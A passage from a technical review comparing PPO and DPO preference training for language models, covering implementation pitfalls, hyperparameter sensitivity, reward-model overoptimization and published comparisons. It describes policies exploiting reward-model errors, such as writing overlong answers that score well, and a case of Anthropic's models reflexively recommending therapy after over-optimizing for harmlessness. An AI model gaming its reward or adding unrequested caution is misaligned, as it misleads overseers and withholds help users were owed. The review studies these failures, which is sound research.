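Training with this recipe stayed stable for 10,000 steps. Human judges preferred the English model's answers to those of the fine-tuned model it started from on 62% of harmlessness prompts, and preferred the earlier model's on 5%. The figures for helpfulness were 44% and 30%. When GPT-4 compared answers with ChatGPT's for harmlessness, training reduced the share of losses from 45% to 24%. Zheng and colleagues call this performance "comparable" with ChatGPT's in their introduction. That is generous, since they concede in their discussion of the results that their models still lagged behind.

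The final evaluation doesn't include a plain PPO model, so it shows that PPO-max improved on supervised fine-tuning but not how much each component contributed. Zheng and colleagues also admit that they prioritized stability over the best final performance and studied only models of about 7 billion parameters in detail.

### Five details and the faults they prevent

Huang and colleagues published an open reproduction of OpenAI's summarization work with a list of 25 implementation details, some of which they took from OpenAI's old code because the original paper hadn't mentioned them. Many are ordinary programming matters, but a mistake in at least five of them can spoil training without causing an error.

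**Dropout**, a common training technique, switches off a random part of the network on each pass. PPO compares a token's current probability with its probability when the policy generated it, and with dropout on, these differ before any learning happens. If a token's probability is 0.30 on one pass and 0.36 on the next, the ratio is already 1.2, the edge of the clipping range. The KL penalties become unreliable for the same reason. Huang and colleagues therefore turn dropout off in both PPO and the earlier training stages.

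Training programs add a padding token to the shorter texts in a batch to make them all the same length, then exclude that token from the loss. Many programmers reused the end-of-text token for padding. This also excludes the real end of each text from the loss, so the model never learns to stop. Models trained this way often continued past the end of their summaries. Using a separate padding token prevents this.

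The reward must be read at the end token, because the numbers a reward model produces at earlier tokens are meaningless. For a summary ending in "leave me alone?", a 1B reward model gave −3.93 at "me", −1.83 at "alone", 0.24 at the question mark and 0.65, the true score, at the end token. A program that reads the number one or two places too early still gets a plausible value, so PPO runs without an error on the wrong reward. The code finds the right position by taking the token before the first padding token, which works only if the padding and end tokens differ.

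**Unfinished responses** have no end token, so they have no valid score. Without a rule for them, the policy would train on an arbitrary number from the last position. Giving them a fixed score of −1 removes this noise and discourages rambling, since a summary that hasn't ended after 53 tokens gets the penalty. But whether −1 works as a penalty depends on the scale of the rewards. Huang and colleagues shifted theirs so that human-written summaries averaged 0, but in two of the examples they print, the fine-tuned model's finished summaries scored −3.4 and −4.0, and a policy that wrote only such summaries would score higher by not finishing them.

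**The value model's starting point** affects the first updates most. A value model that starts with random predictions produces meaningless advantages, and the policy may drift before the predictions improve. Huang and colleagues follow OpenAI and start the value model as a copy of the reward model. This detail is less settled than the others, since Zheng and colleagues found that starting from the fine-tuned language model gave similar final results, and that training the value model alone beforehand improved stability more.

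### Twelve runs with one learning rate

OpenAI had searched for good learning rates separately for supervised fine-tuning, reward-model training and PPO. Huang and colleagues used 3e-6 for all three stages and all three model sizes, without searching. They trained four PPO models at each size, with different random seeds, and reported the failures along with the successes.

GPT-3.5 compared the resulting summaries with human-written ones and chose the best 6.9B model's nearly 80% of the time. Results improved with model size, as they had for OpenAI. Longer summaries tended to win more often, and PPO's were longer than the fine-tuned models', but PPO also won when the summaries were of similar length.

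Length also explained the apparent effect of one optional detail. When Huang and colleagues divided the rewards in each batch by their spread, the preference rate fell, but the summaries had become shorter. At equal length, the model performed about the same with and without this step.

Two of the four 1B runs failed silently. Their KL divergences from the reference model reached about 50 and 85, and GPT-3.5 chose their summaries less than 20% of the time. One of these models wrote whole sentences with no spaces between the words. For a 53-token summary, a divergence of 85 means the policy gave each token about five times the probability that the reference model did, on geometric average.

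These runs did have a KL penalty, with $\beta=0.05$. It took 2.5 points off the reward in one run and 4.25 in the other, but the reward model's scores rose by more than that, so both runs ended with a higher value of the full objective. Someone who chose among the four 1B models by that value would have picked a collapsed one.

The reward model was probably a major cause. At 1B parameters it agreed with GPT-3.5 on only about 40% of pairs, which is worse than chance, compared with 73% at 2.8B and 77% at 6.9B. The other two 1B runs used reward models of the same size and didn't drift as far, so chance also played a part. Four runs are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show why a single successful run isn't much reassurance.

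The reproduction partly supports the tooling explanation. With correct code, one published learning rate worked across a nearly sevenfold range of model sizes. But summarizing Reddit posts is an easy case. Huang and colleagues chose it because the texts are short and bad summaries are easy to recognize.

### The settings a user had to choose

The table shows how much the choices varied across three published PPO recipes. The DPO column gives the range across Huang and colleagues, Kutalev and Markoff, and *OpenRLHF*, except for β, which comes from Huang and colleagues alone. *OpenRLHF*'s β of 0.01 comes from its example script.

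| Setting | PPO, Zheng and colleagues | PPO, Huang and colleagues | PPO, *OpenRLHF* | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate of the policy | 5e-7 | 3e-6 | 5e-7 | 1e-8 to 3e-6 |
| Learning rate of the value model | 1.65e-6 | 3e-6 | 9e-6 | None |
| Responses sampled per batch | 128 | 512 | 1,024 | None |
| Batch size for each update | 32 | 512 | 128 | 64 to 256 |
| Passes | Not given | 4 per batch | 1 per batch | 1 to 6 over the dataset |
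| β | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| λ | 0.9 | 0.95 | Not given | None |
| Clipping range ε | Not given | 0.2 | 0.2 | None |
| Normalization | Rewards | Advantages | Rewards and advantages | None |
| Start of the value model | Reward model, then trained alone | Reward model | Reward model, then trained alone | None |

DPO requires four of these ten choices. A PPO user also has to choose the sampling temperature, the maximum response length, the score for unfinished responses and the limits for clipping rewards, and has to train a reward model, which has its own settings. Dropping the value model would remove three rows of the table.

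PPO is somewhat easier to tune than its number of settings suggests, because many can stay at their usual values. Zheng and colleagues saw little effect from changing the policy's clipping range and no noticeable effect from clipping the overall gradient. But the recipes also disagree on choices that matter. OpenRLHF sets the value model's learning rate to 18 times the policy's, whereas Huang and colleagues use the same rate for both.

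### What documentation could and couldn't solve

When critics complained about undocumented details, defenders of PPO could reasonably reply that people only have to write them down once. Turning dropout off in a shared library turns it off for every user. OpenRLHF came with eleven such measures, including reading the reward only at the end token, initializing the value model from the reward model, and freezing the policy at first while the value model learns. By 2024, a newcomer could install a package and get most of what Huang and colleagues had worked out.

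A setting that works for one model and reward model may fail for another. Kutalev and Markoff tried the reward normalization that Zheng and colleagues recommend, but their runs "often diverged suddenly". They got much better results by normalizing the advantages in each batch, as the TRL and trlX libraries do.

Normalizing advantages has its own drawback late in training, when there is little left to learn. Suppose the advantages are +2 and −2 in an early batch and +0.02 and −0.02 in a late one. Normalization turns both pairs into +1 and −1, so the late batch changes the policy as strongly as the early one, although its differences are mostly noise. Kutalev and Markoff saw their models gradually deteriorate for this reason. Their solution was to monitor a set of standard benchmarks during training and stop when a score began to fall, or else to lower the learning rate once the reward had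 risen enough.

Logging length, perplexity and KL divergence helps researchers notice a silent failure sooner, but it doesn't recover the computation already spent. Once a fix for a padding bug is documented, later users can avoid the bug, but each new combination of model, reward model and data can still collapse in its own way. For a group that could do only a few runs, the risk of losing one was a more serious objection to PPO than the number of implementation details.

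### DPO's sensitivity to β and the learning rate

DPO has no separate reward model to collapse against, but its results also depend heavily on settings. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, over grids of learning rates and β values. Among the 4B models, the best and worst settings were about 295 Elo points apart, so the best model would beat the worst in about 84.5% of comparisons.

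DPO's gain over the fine-tuned starting model was 176 points, and the worst settings left the model below that starting point. A wide enough grid will always contain some bad settings, so the spread in results depends partly on which settings the researchers tried. But their learning rates were all within the range that other published DPO recipes use.

With DPO, the natural way to choose among runs, taking the one with the lowest loss on held-out preference pairs, can also select poor settings without any sign of a problem. Mahadik and colleagues scored the settings chosen this way on a scale from 0 for the best available to 1 for the worst. On chat evaluations, the choices averaged 0.62, and for the 0.6B model the method picked the worst settings. This is partly because β appears in the loss, so losses at different values of β aren't directly comparable. But even among runs with the same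 β, the correlation between loss and overall performance ranged from −0.67 to 0.67, depending on the model size.

The best settings depend on what one measures. For Qwen3-4B, a learning rate of 4e-7 gave the best chat performance, while 2e-6 did best on fixed tests of knowledge and reasoning. Good settings for one model size or preference dataset also didn't reliably carry over to another. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) reports that with Llama models, DPO got steadily worse as the learning rate fell from 1e-6 to 5e-7, so lower rates were not tested. A cutoff of 5e-7 would have excluded the best chat setting for Qwen3-4B.

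β and the learning rate are also hard to tune separately. On the first training step, the weight on each pair's gradient is β/2, so lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the gradient ten times smaller. With plain gradient descent this has the same effect as a ten times lower learning rate, as *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) points out. A user who lowers β to let the policy move further from the reference model may find that it moves less, because training has slowed down. (The Adam optimizer should cancel much of this, since it divides each update by the recent size of the gradient.) The paper proposes a loss with the same optimum in which β no longer directly scales the updates.

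Several other methods adjust β automatically. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) describes β-DPO, which sets β according to the quality of the preference pairs, and ε-DPO, which sets it for each pair separately. β-DPO adds a new setting that controls how it filters out unusual pairs, and ε-DPO adds one that controls how far β may move.

*An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026), by contrast, reports that varying DPO's β and learning rate made only modest differences. The models had to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing, with the correct label as the chosen response and the wrong one as the rejected response. Less can go wrong in a narrow task with unambiguous answers than in open conversation.

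PPO and DPO are both sensitive to their settings, and both need an outside evaluation to show whether a run has worked. They differ more in how much computation another attempt takes. *Pre-DPO* (2025), which calls tuning "crucial" for preference optimization, describes a search of 15 runs: seven values of β at one learning rate, then four learning rates for each of the two best settings. Mahadik and colleagues found that the first 20 to 30% of a run often gives a useful ranking of the candidates, so most of the runs could end early. At the sizes Huang and colleagues used, even 15 full runs would together take about 40% of the computation of a single PPO run.

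## Keeping the reward model current

A reward model's weights stay fixed during a PPO run, while the policy moves away from the kind of responses that people compared. A reward model whose accuracy has fallen for this reason is stale. The usual remedy is to have people compare responses from the latest policy and train the reward model again, which takes annotators as well as GPUs. (A verifiable reward, such as a unit test, doesn't depend on old comparisons in this way.)

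*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives an example in which a small reward model picked the best of several answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 candidates it picked "A sponge", with a score of 0.23. From 100 it picked an answer about a tornado full of sharp debris, with a score of 0.90. A much larger reward model gave the sponge 0.48 and the tornado −0.34. With more answers to choose from, the small model picked one that its own errors led it to overrate.

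### How true reward depends on distance

Measuring this effect with human judges would have required far too many comparisons, so Gao and colleagues at OpenAI used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. Finally, they trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each smaller reward model, using PPO without a KL penalty, and tracked the true reward.

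Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point. The true reward gained over the starting policy followed

$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}}-\beta_{\text{RL}}\log d).$$

The first constant describes how fast the true reward rises with distance, and the second describes how strongly the gains fall off. $\beta_{\text{RL}}$ is unrelated to the KL coefficient $\beta$. The formula fails very close to the start, where it gives an infinite slope.

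The peak is where the derivative, $\alpha_{\text{RL}}-\beta_{\text{RL}}\log d-\beta_{\text{RL}}$, equals zero:

$$d^*=e^{\alpha_{\text{RL}}/\beta_{\text{RL}}-1},\qquad R(d^*)=\beta_{\text{RL}}\,d^*$$

The gain returns to zero at $e$ times this distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak. The table uses invented constants, $\alpha_{\text{RL}}=1$ and $\beta_{\text{RL}}=0.4$, which put the peak at a KL divergence of about 20.

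| KL divergence | Distance $d$ | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.24 | 1.52 |
| 20 | 4.47 | 1.79 |
| 50 | 7.07 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 10.00 | 0.79 |
| 148 | 12.17 | 0.01 |

In this example, the policy makes 85% of its possible gain by a KL divergence of 5, and by 100 it has lost more than half of the maximum gain. The loss would not show up in the small reward model's score, because in the experiments such scores kept rising roughly in proportion to $d$. Between KL divergences of 20 and 100, that score would more than double.

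Larger reward models had a lower $\beta_{\text{RL}}$, while $\alpha_{\text{RL}}$ hardly changed with size. The peak is very sensitive to $\beta_{\text{RL}}$. Lowering it from 0.4 to 0.3 in the example moves the peak from a KL divergence of 20 to 106. More data also helped, but reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Policy size had little effect on where the peak fell, with policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaking at almost the same KL divergence.

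Adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping the run early, because the true reward at any given KL divergence was the same with the penalty as without it. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings, but it fits Zheng and colleagues' finding that the penalty kept long runs stable. A KL penalty can keep the policy within the region where the reward model is reliable, but it doesn't enlarge that region.

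### What new comparisons can correct

Gao and colleagues discuss four ways a reward model can mislead a policy, and they use two of them to interpret the constants in their law. One is noise: if the score is the true reward plus random error, optimizing a policy for high scores partly selects for errors that raise the score. If both the true reward and the error are normally distributed, and the error has a third of the true reward's variance, three quarters of the apparent gain is real. This kind of noise makes progress look larger than it is but never makes the true reward fall.

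The other is a shift to responses unlike those in the training data, which they think is the main cause of the fall. Suppose longer answers were always better in the comparisons. The reward model learns to favor length, and the policy writes longer and longer answers, past the point where people like them. New comparisons that include these overlong answers can correct the mistake.

The scaling law gives an estimate of how much this helps. Suppose a team uses $k$ reward models in turn, each for a distance of $d/k$. Adding up the gains from all the rounds gives

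$$R=d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}}-\beta_{\text{RL}}\log d+\beta_{\text{RL}}\log k),$$

which is $\beta_{\text{RL}}\,d\log k$ more than with a single reward model. In the example above, one reward model leaves a gain of 0.79 at a distance of 10. Two reward models, each used for a distance of 5, give 3.56. But Gao and colleagues didn't run this experiment. Their calculation assumes that distances add up from one round to the next and that every new reward model has the same two constants. It can't hold for any number of rounds, because the law breaks down at short distances.

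A team could instead collect more comparisons at the outset, but this has steeply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study a simplified model in which the true rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed. They prove that the average gain can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}},$$

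where $M$ is the number of comparisons, $K$ the KL divergence allowed, $\sigma$ the spread of the true rewards and $p$ the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving the policy further doesn't raise this limit. Doubling the number of comparisons raises the useful KL divergence by only about 0.7.

Aouad and colleagues tested this with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. The best gain in true reward closely followed the square root of $\log M$, which rises by only 40% over that 500-fold range. They chose or reweighted responses from a fixed model instead of training a policy, so their KL budgets don't carry over directly to PPO, which uses far more KL divergence for the same gain. The proof also assumes that nobody uses knowledge of the rewards to choose which responses to compare.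 A team that refreshes its reward model breaks this assumption, because it has people compare responses from a policy trained to score well, and Aouad and colleagues leave this case open.

### Weekly updates at Anthropic and Meta

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic kept its reward model current. Crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose between two responses at each turn. Every week or so, the researchers added the new comparisons to the old ones, trained a new reward model and a new policy, and put that policy into the chat interface. Reinforcement learning tends to narrow the range of a model's responses, so they deployed several versions at once to keep the data varied.

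The comparisons came from three sources, and the last column shows how often the final reward model agreed with the workers' choices on held-out pairs from each.

| Responses came from | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons | Reward-model accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The initial model, before RLHF | 44,000 | 42,000 | 74% |
| The initial model, with a reward model choosing the best of (usually) 16 responses | 52,000 | 2,000 | 70% |
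| RLHF policies, updated about weekly for five weeks | 22,000 | None | 67% |

The drop from 74% to 67% occurred because good responses are harder to tell apart than mediocre ones. Staleness doesn't explain it, since this reward model had trained on data from all three sources. Each round of improvement makes the next set of comparisons harder to learn from.

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policies from the weekly updates to earlier ones, but the later policies also had about 20% more data and better settings. Bai and colleagues therefore ran a controlled test with two 52-billion-parameter policies, each using about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and the same settings. One policy's comparisons were all between responses from the initial model. The other's came in equal parts from the three sources, and crowdworkers clearly preferred this policy. The test shows that comparisons between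 better responses are more useful than the same number between worse ones. It is weaker evidence for the value of weekly updates, because a third of the mixture came from selecting among the initial model's responses, which requires a reward model but no reinforcement learning.

Fresh comparisons don't help if annotators answer the wrong question. At one stage, many of Anthropic's policies recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues concluded that they had over-optimized for harmlessness. They had asked workers on the harmlessness task to provoke the model and pick the more harmful response, so the conversations contained few sophisticated answers to harmful requests. The researchers partly solved the problem by using more helpfulness prompts in training, and planned to have workers choose the best response in future.

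Each weekly update took about 4,400 comparisons. At 3 cents each, these would cost $132, as much as Microsoft's 2023 price for a whole PPO run on a 6.7-billion-parameter model. The real price was surely higher, since a worker has to write a message and read two responses. At an assumed price of $1 per comparison, the labels would cost $4,400 a week, and all 162,000 comparisons would cost $162,000. For a small group, labelling could easily cost more than the computation.

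According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta collected human comparisons in weekly batches. Its chat model's responses changed as the model improved, and reward-model accuracy "can quickly degrade" without examples of the new responses. Meta therefore collected comparisons of responses from its latest models before each new round of tuning.

### Why accuracy is a poor warning

A team that can't collect new comparisons will probably judge its reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, which can be misleading. Zheng and colleagues' 200-step reward model, trained on only about a fifth of the data, matched the fully trained one in accuracy but did badly in PPO. Held-out pairs come from the same source as the training pairs, so accuracy on them doesn't measure how well the reward model will score a policy whose outputs no longer resemble those pairs.

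The experiment doesn't show what went wrong, however, because the reward model also supplied the starting weights of the value model, and the early version may have failed in either role. Accuracy also doesn't measure confidence. A reward model that gives the preferred response a 55% chance in every pair is as accurate as one that gives it 95%, but its loss is 0.60 instead of 0.05. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with the same loss on held-out data hold up equally well under optimization, whatever their size and amount of training data. Loss may therefore be a better guide than accuracy, though it still measures performance only on the old kind of responses.

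The worst errors can reveal more than either average. Zheng and colleagues examined the Chinese test pairs on which their reward model's scores differed most from human preferences. The response it scored higher was typically much longer and often contained invented facts. Such errors may be too rare to lower the average accuracy much, but PPO can train the language model to produce these responses regularly.

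### Old preference pairs in DPO

DPO removes the separate reward model, but its preference data also becomes less informative as the policy changes. The data still accurately records which responses people preferred, but pairs the policy has already learned contribute less to training. Once a pair's margin rises from 0 to 3, its weight in the gradient falls from $\sigma(0) = 0.5$ to $\sigma(-3) \approx 0.047$, less than a tenth of the original. By then, the policy may be making mistakes that appear in none of the pairs.

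*Just Say What You Want* (2024) proposes a method for generating new pairs in rounds. It similarly argues that pairs with a large gap in quality are useful early on, but that the policy later needs pairs whose responses are closer in quality. The authors designed the method around this belief, which is consistent with how the DPO gradient works.

In PPO, a stale reward model gives new responses the wrong scores. DPO doesn't score new responses, and their probabilities change as a side effect of training on other text. Even so, DPO over-optimizes in a surprisingly similar way. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the law from Gao and colleagues to DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's judgements in place of the true reward. The law described how win rates changed with distance from the reference model, with half the typical error of a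 quadratic curve. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between win rate and KL divergence, but it didn't prevent over-optimization and may have made it worse.

A separate reward model can even be an advantage when the labels contain mistakes. In *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024) conclude that a reward model can smooth out noisy labels, while DPO tends to overfit to them and does worse on unfamiliar prompts. The survey, which covers work up to September 2025, also reports that offline DPO generally trails online methods. It draws on other people's experiments, which used different models and data, so it is better evidence of a general pattern than of the size of the gap.

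### Repeated rounds of DPO

Iterative DPO, which Hu recommended for its convenience, also keeps the preference pairs current. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) describes a version of iterative training in which two current policies each generate one response in a pair, a "preference oracle" decides which is better, and the next round trains on everything collected so far. The oracle can be a group of people, a reward model or a general-purpose language model.

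Iterative and online DPO bring back much of what DPO had removed, because the policy must generate text during training and someone or something must judge it. Using an existing language model as the judge saves the work of training a reward model, but that judge, like a reward model, can become unreliable on responses unlike those it was developed on. Meta's routine for keeping its preference data current changed little. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta collected preference data for reward modelling and DPO on a version of Llama 3 that handles images. People compared responses from a pool of the best recent models, and Meta updated the pool every week.

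Repeating DPO can also make a model worse. Fu and Xue (2026), in *TPMM-DPO*, ran three rounds on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. After each round, the new policy generated responses, a 13-billion-parameter reward model ranked them, and the researchers reversed a fixed share of the resulting labels at random. These are the percentages of comparisons in which GPT-4.1-nano preferred the trained model to the supervised fine-tuned model it started from:

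| Labels reversed | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2 | 62.0 | 63.9 |
| 10% | 56.8 | 61.5 | 59.7 |
| 30% | 53.0 | 55.4 | 53.2 |
| 50% | 50.6 | 50.1 | 49.0 |
| 70% | 49.2 | 46.7 | 42.8 |

The model improved in every round when the labels were clean, but it got worse in the third round when 10% of them were reversed. The decline was larger on prompts from another dataset, where the win rate rose from 54.2% to 57.4% and then fell to 51.1%.

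Fu and Xue blame the usual practice of using the latest policy as the next round's reference model, because any errors the policy has learned carry over into the next round. This practice also weakens the limit on how far the policy can move. Suppose each of three rounds ends at a KL divergence of 9 from its own reference model, which is a distance of 3 when distance is measured as the square root of KL divergence. If the distances add up, as Gao and colleagues assume, the final policy is at a distance of 9 from the original model, a KL divergence of 81.

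With 10% of labels reversed, the win rate rose to 68.4% in the third round when Fu and Xue used a weighted average of all earlier policies as the reference model. A plain average reached 63.7%. Much of the instability therefore seems to have come from the choice of reference model, which is fairly easy to change. But the experiment used only one small model, and random reversals are a mild test because a real judge tends to repeat the same mistakes, such as favoring long answers, and a policy can learn to exploit them.

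Fu and Xue also used the same reward model as the judge in every round. The policy kept getting new pairs, but the reward model was never updated with new data on human preferences. The gain that Gao and colleagues calculated for repeated rounds depends on updating the reward model too. In this experiment, three rounds with clean labels weren't enough to make the fixed reward model unreliable, though longer training might be.

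### Training on another model's responses

A university group without annotators could not refresh a reward model. It could use Anthropic's public HH-RLHF dataset, but the responses in the dataset's helpfulness pairs came almost entirely from 52-billion-parameter models. Zheng and colleagues used this dataset for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, so their English reward model had been trained on other models' responses before it scored any of Llama's.

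Bai and colleagues had the same problem at Anthropic. Their smaller policies were generally harder to keep stable, and they thought this was probably because the comparisons came from 52-billion-parameter models. Policies more than fifty times smaller still improved despite the mismatch.

DPO has this mismatch too when it uses public preference pairs. Fine-tuning on the preferred responses first, as Rafailov and colleagues recommend, brings the policy closer to the data at the start but doesn't supply comparisons for the responses it generates later. A group that chose DPO over PPO with a fixed reward model lost the reward model's estimates for new responses, but it didn't lose any new human feedback, because neither method would have provided any.

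## What the comparisons of 2023 showed

The practical objections to PPO would have mattered less if PPO had clearly produced better models. The best-known evidence that it didn't came from the DPO paper. Rafailov and colleagues compared DPO with PPO on continuing movie reviews, summarizing Reddit posts and answering questions in a dialogue. The quality of the PPO baseline varied a lot between tasks. They tuned their own implementation for the reviews but had no working PPO model for the dialogue task.

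### Movie reviews with a known reward

In the first task, the policy received the first two to eight tokens of a movie review and had to continue the review in a positive tone. An existing sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, so the researchers could measure it exactly, which is impossible when the goal is to please people. They fine-tuned GPT-2-large on reviews, used it to generate four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, and ranked them with the classifier. This gave six pairs per opening, or 150,000 in total.

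They then compared the reward each method achieved at a given KL divergence from the reference model. Suppose half of the reference model's continuations are positive. A policy that wrote only those, in the same relative proportions, would get a perfect score at a KL divergence of $\log 2$, or about 0.69. A policy that gets the same score at a divergence of 10 has changed in many ways that did not increase its reward.

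The sweep included 22 runs, some of them with simpler baselines. The PPO runs used target KL divergences of 3, 6, 9 and 12, and the DPO runs used β values of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5. The researchers tested each policy every 100 training steps. DPO had the highest reward at every level of KL divergence.

The comparison was fair to PPO, which Rafailov and colleagues ran in three versions. One used a reward model trained on the pairs, as in ordinary RLHF, and the other two took their rewards directly from the classifier. One of those two used the default settings of the TRL library. For the other, they normalized the rewards, sampled 1,024 responses per step and tuned the settings further. DPO beat both classifier versions, although it was trained only on which of two continuations the classifier scored higher.

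This is the paper's best evidence against PPO, because a bad reward model can't explain the result. PPO had the same optimum as DPO and was trained with the true reward, but it produced a worse policy than DPO did from comparisons. That supports the explanation that the algorithm was at fault, at least for a model with under a billion parameters.

The task also suited DPO unusually well. The reference model had generated all the pairs, the labels had no human noise, and good continuations were already common among the model's samples. Under these conditions, exploration does little to improve a policy.

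### Summaries of Reddit posts

For summarization, Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, and the human comparisons from OpenAI's earlier work. GPT-4 compared each method's summaries with human-written ones. DPO's summaries won about 61% of the time and PPO's 57%, both at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely next token. At higher temperatures, which make the choice more random, PPO's win rate could fall to that of the base model, while DPO's fell much less. The researchers said they had not meaningfully tuned β for DPO.

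They also asked volunteers, mostly Stanford students, to compare summaries directly. Each row of this table gives the share of comparisons that a method won against PPO at temperature 0:

| Method and temperature | Human judgements | Humans | GPT-4, simple prompt | GPT-4, prompt that also asks for concision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, 0.25 | 272 | 58% | 47% | 54% |
| Supervised fine-tuning, 0.25 | 122 | 43% | 27% | 32% |
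| PPO, 1.0 | 199 | 17% | 13% | 12% |

With 272 human judgements, the margin of error on DPO's 58% win rate is about 6 points either way, and somewhat more in practice because two people judged many of the same pairs. So DPO was probably better, by an uncertain amount. When GPT-4 judged the pairs, PPO came out slightly ahead with the simple prompt and DPO slightly ahead with the second. The researchers reasonably used the second prompt for the main results because its win rates were closer to the human ones. Still, a 4-point lead is small when rewording the prompt can shift a comparison by 7 points and change the winner.

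The DPO paper's appendix gives PPO's settings for the movie reviews but not for the summaries, so readers can judge the PPO summarization model only by its results. It won 57% of the human comparisons against supervised fine-tuning. The DPO paper had started from a model fine-tuned with trlX, a library from Havrilla and colleagues. They later reported a win rate above 70% for their own PPO models, which had 6 and 20 billion parameters, on the same dataset and also with human judges. This suggests that the DPO paper's baseline could have been stronger, but the two studies used different models and judges, and perhaps different sampling temperatures. The DPO paper's PPO model also had a higher win rate over fine-tuning, 68%, with GPT-4 as the judge and the second prompt.

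The bottom row of the table is also odd. PPO learns from randomly sampled responses, so it should improve those. Yet people preferred the summaries written at temperature 1 to those written at temperature 0 only 17% of the time. Settings such as a strong KL penalty or too short a training run could explain this.

The researchers also tested both summarizers on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, which neither had seen in training. At temperature 0, DPO's win rate against the reference summaries was 0.36 and PPO's was 0.26. At temperature 0.25, the rates were 0.31 and 0.23. These results are evidence against the idea that PPO would handle unfamiliar text better because it had trained on extra unlabelled Reddit posts, which DPO had not. But the test used the same two models as the earlier comparison, so if the PPO run was weak, both tests share that flaw.

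### Dialogue without a PPO baseline

The third task used single questions from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, an open base model, on the preferred responses and then applied DPO. For PPO, they tested a public model instead of training their own, and found no prompt or sampling temperature at which it beat the base Pythia-2.8B prompted with only two worked examples.

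The Hugging Face user reciprocate (2023) had uploaded the PPO model on 20 January as *ppo_hh_pythia-6B*. The repository holds weights, a configuration and a tokenizer, but no README with prompting instructions or evaluation results. The two weight files total 13.85 GB at 2 bytes per parameter, so the model has about 6.9 billion parameters, more than twice as many as the model it couldn't beat.

This suggests that the public tooling of early 2023 was poor. Capable researchers looked for a ready-made PPO dialogue model, took one they described as coming from a well-known source, and couldn't get useful answers from it. Anyone else would have had the same trouble and would naturally have blamed PPO.

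But one failed checkpoint can't show what PPO does when it works. The failure may have come from the wrong prompt format, over-optimization of a poor reward model, or the fine-tuning before PPO. Havrilla and colleagues reported in December that human judges preferred their PPO dialogue models to fine-tuned models of the same size at least 60% of the time, at every size from 160 million to 20 billion parameters. But the fine-tuning had done damage. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, the 6.9-billion-parameter base model scored 15.1%, the fine-tuned version 2.7% and the PPO version 3.0%. A PPO model could therefore improve on its starting point and still compare poorly with a well-prompted base model. This may have happened to the January checkpoint, but that is a guess.

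#### Best-of-128 as a stand-in

Rafailov and colleagues used best-of-128 sampling in place of PPO. They sampled 128 responses from the fine-tuned model and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. They called this a "rough proxy for PPO-level performance" because it optimizes the same reward and had done well on summaries. Sampling more than 128 responses brought no further gain. DPO did about as well as best-of-128 or better, and it was the only computationally efficient method whose answers improved on the preferred responses in the dataset.

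Matching best-of-128 is an achievement for DPO, since best-of-128 has to write 128 answers for every one it gives. Best-of-128 also avoids the difficulties of reinforcement learning, so it is a sensible check on the reward model.

As a measure of PPO it has a limit, because it can only choose among answers that the fine-tuned model already writes. Choosing the best of $n$ samples moves the output distribution by a KL divergence of at most

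$$\log n-\frac{n-1}{n},$$

which is about 3.9 for $n=128$. PPO can go much further, into better answers or into nonsense. So the dialogue experiment compares DPO with a good reranker, and the size of the gap between that reranker and a good PPO run has to come from somewhere else.

### AlpacaFarm

Researchers at Stanford had measured that gap in the same month. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built *AlpacaFarm* as a cheap way to compare methods that learn from preferences. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on 10,000 instructions and started every method from the resulting model. They then collected preferences between pairs of its responses to another 10,000 instructions, and gave PPO a further 20,000 instructions without labels.

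AlpacaFarm collected two sets of preferences. Sixteen crowdworkers supplied one for about $3,000, or 30 cents a comparison. OpenAI's models supplied the other, prompted in 13 different ways to imitate a pool of annotators, with a quarter of their answers reversed at random to mimic human inconsistency. Before the reversals, the simulated annotators agreed with the majority of three humans 65% of the time, compared with 66% for a fourth human.

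Judges then compared each trained model's responses to 805 instructions with those of OpenAI's text-davinci-003. The first column shows win rates for models trained on simulated preferences and evaluated by simulated judges, and the second shows win rates for models trained on human preferences and evaluated by people.

| Method | Simulated win rate | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |
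| DPO | 46.8% | Not tested |
| Best of 1,024 samples | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Expert iteration (fine-tuning on best-of-16 samples) | 41.9% | 45.7% |
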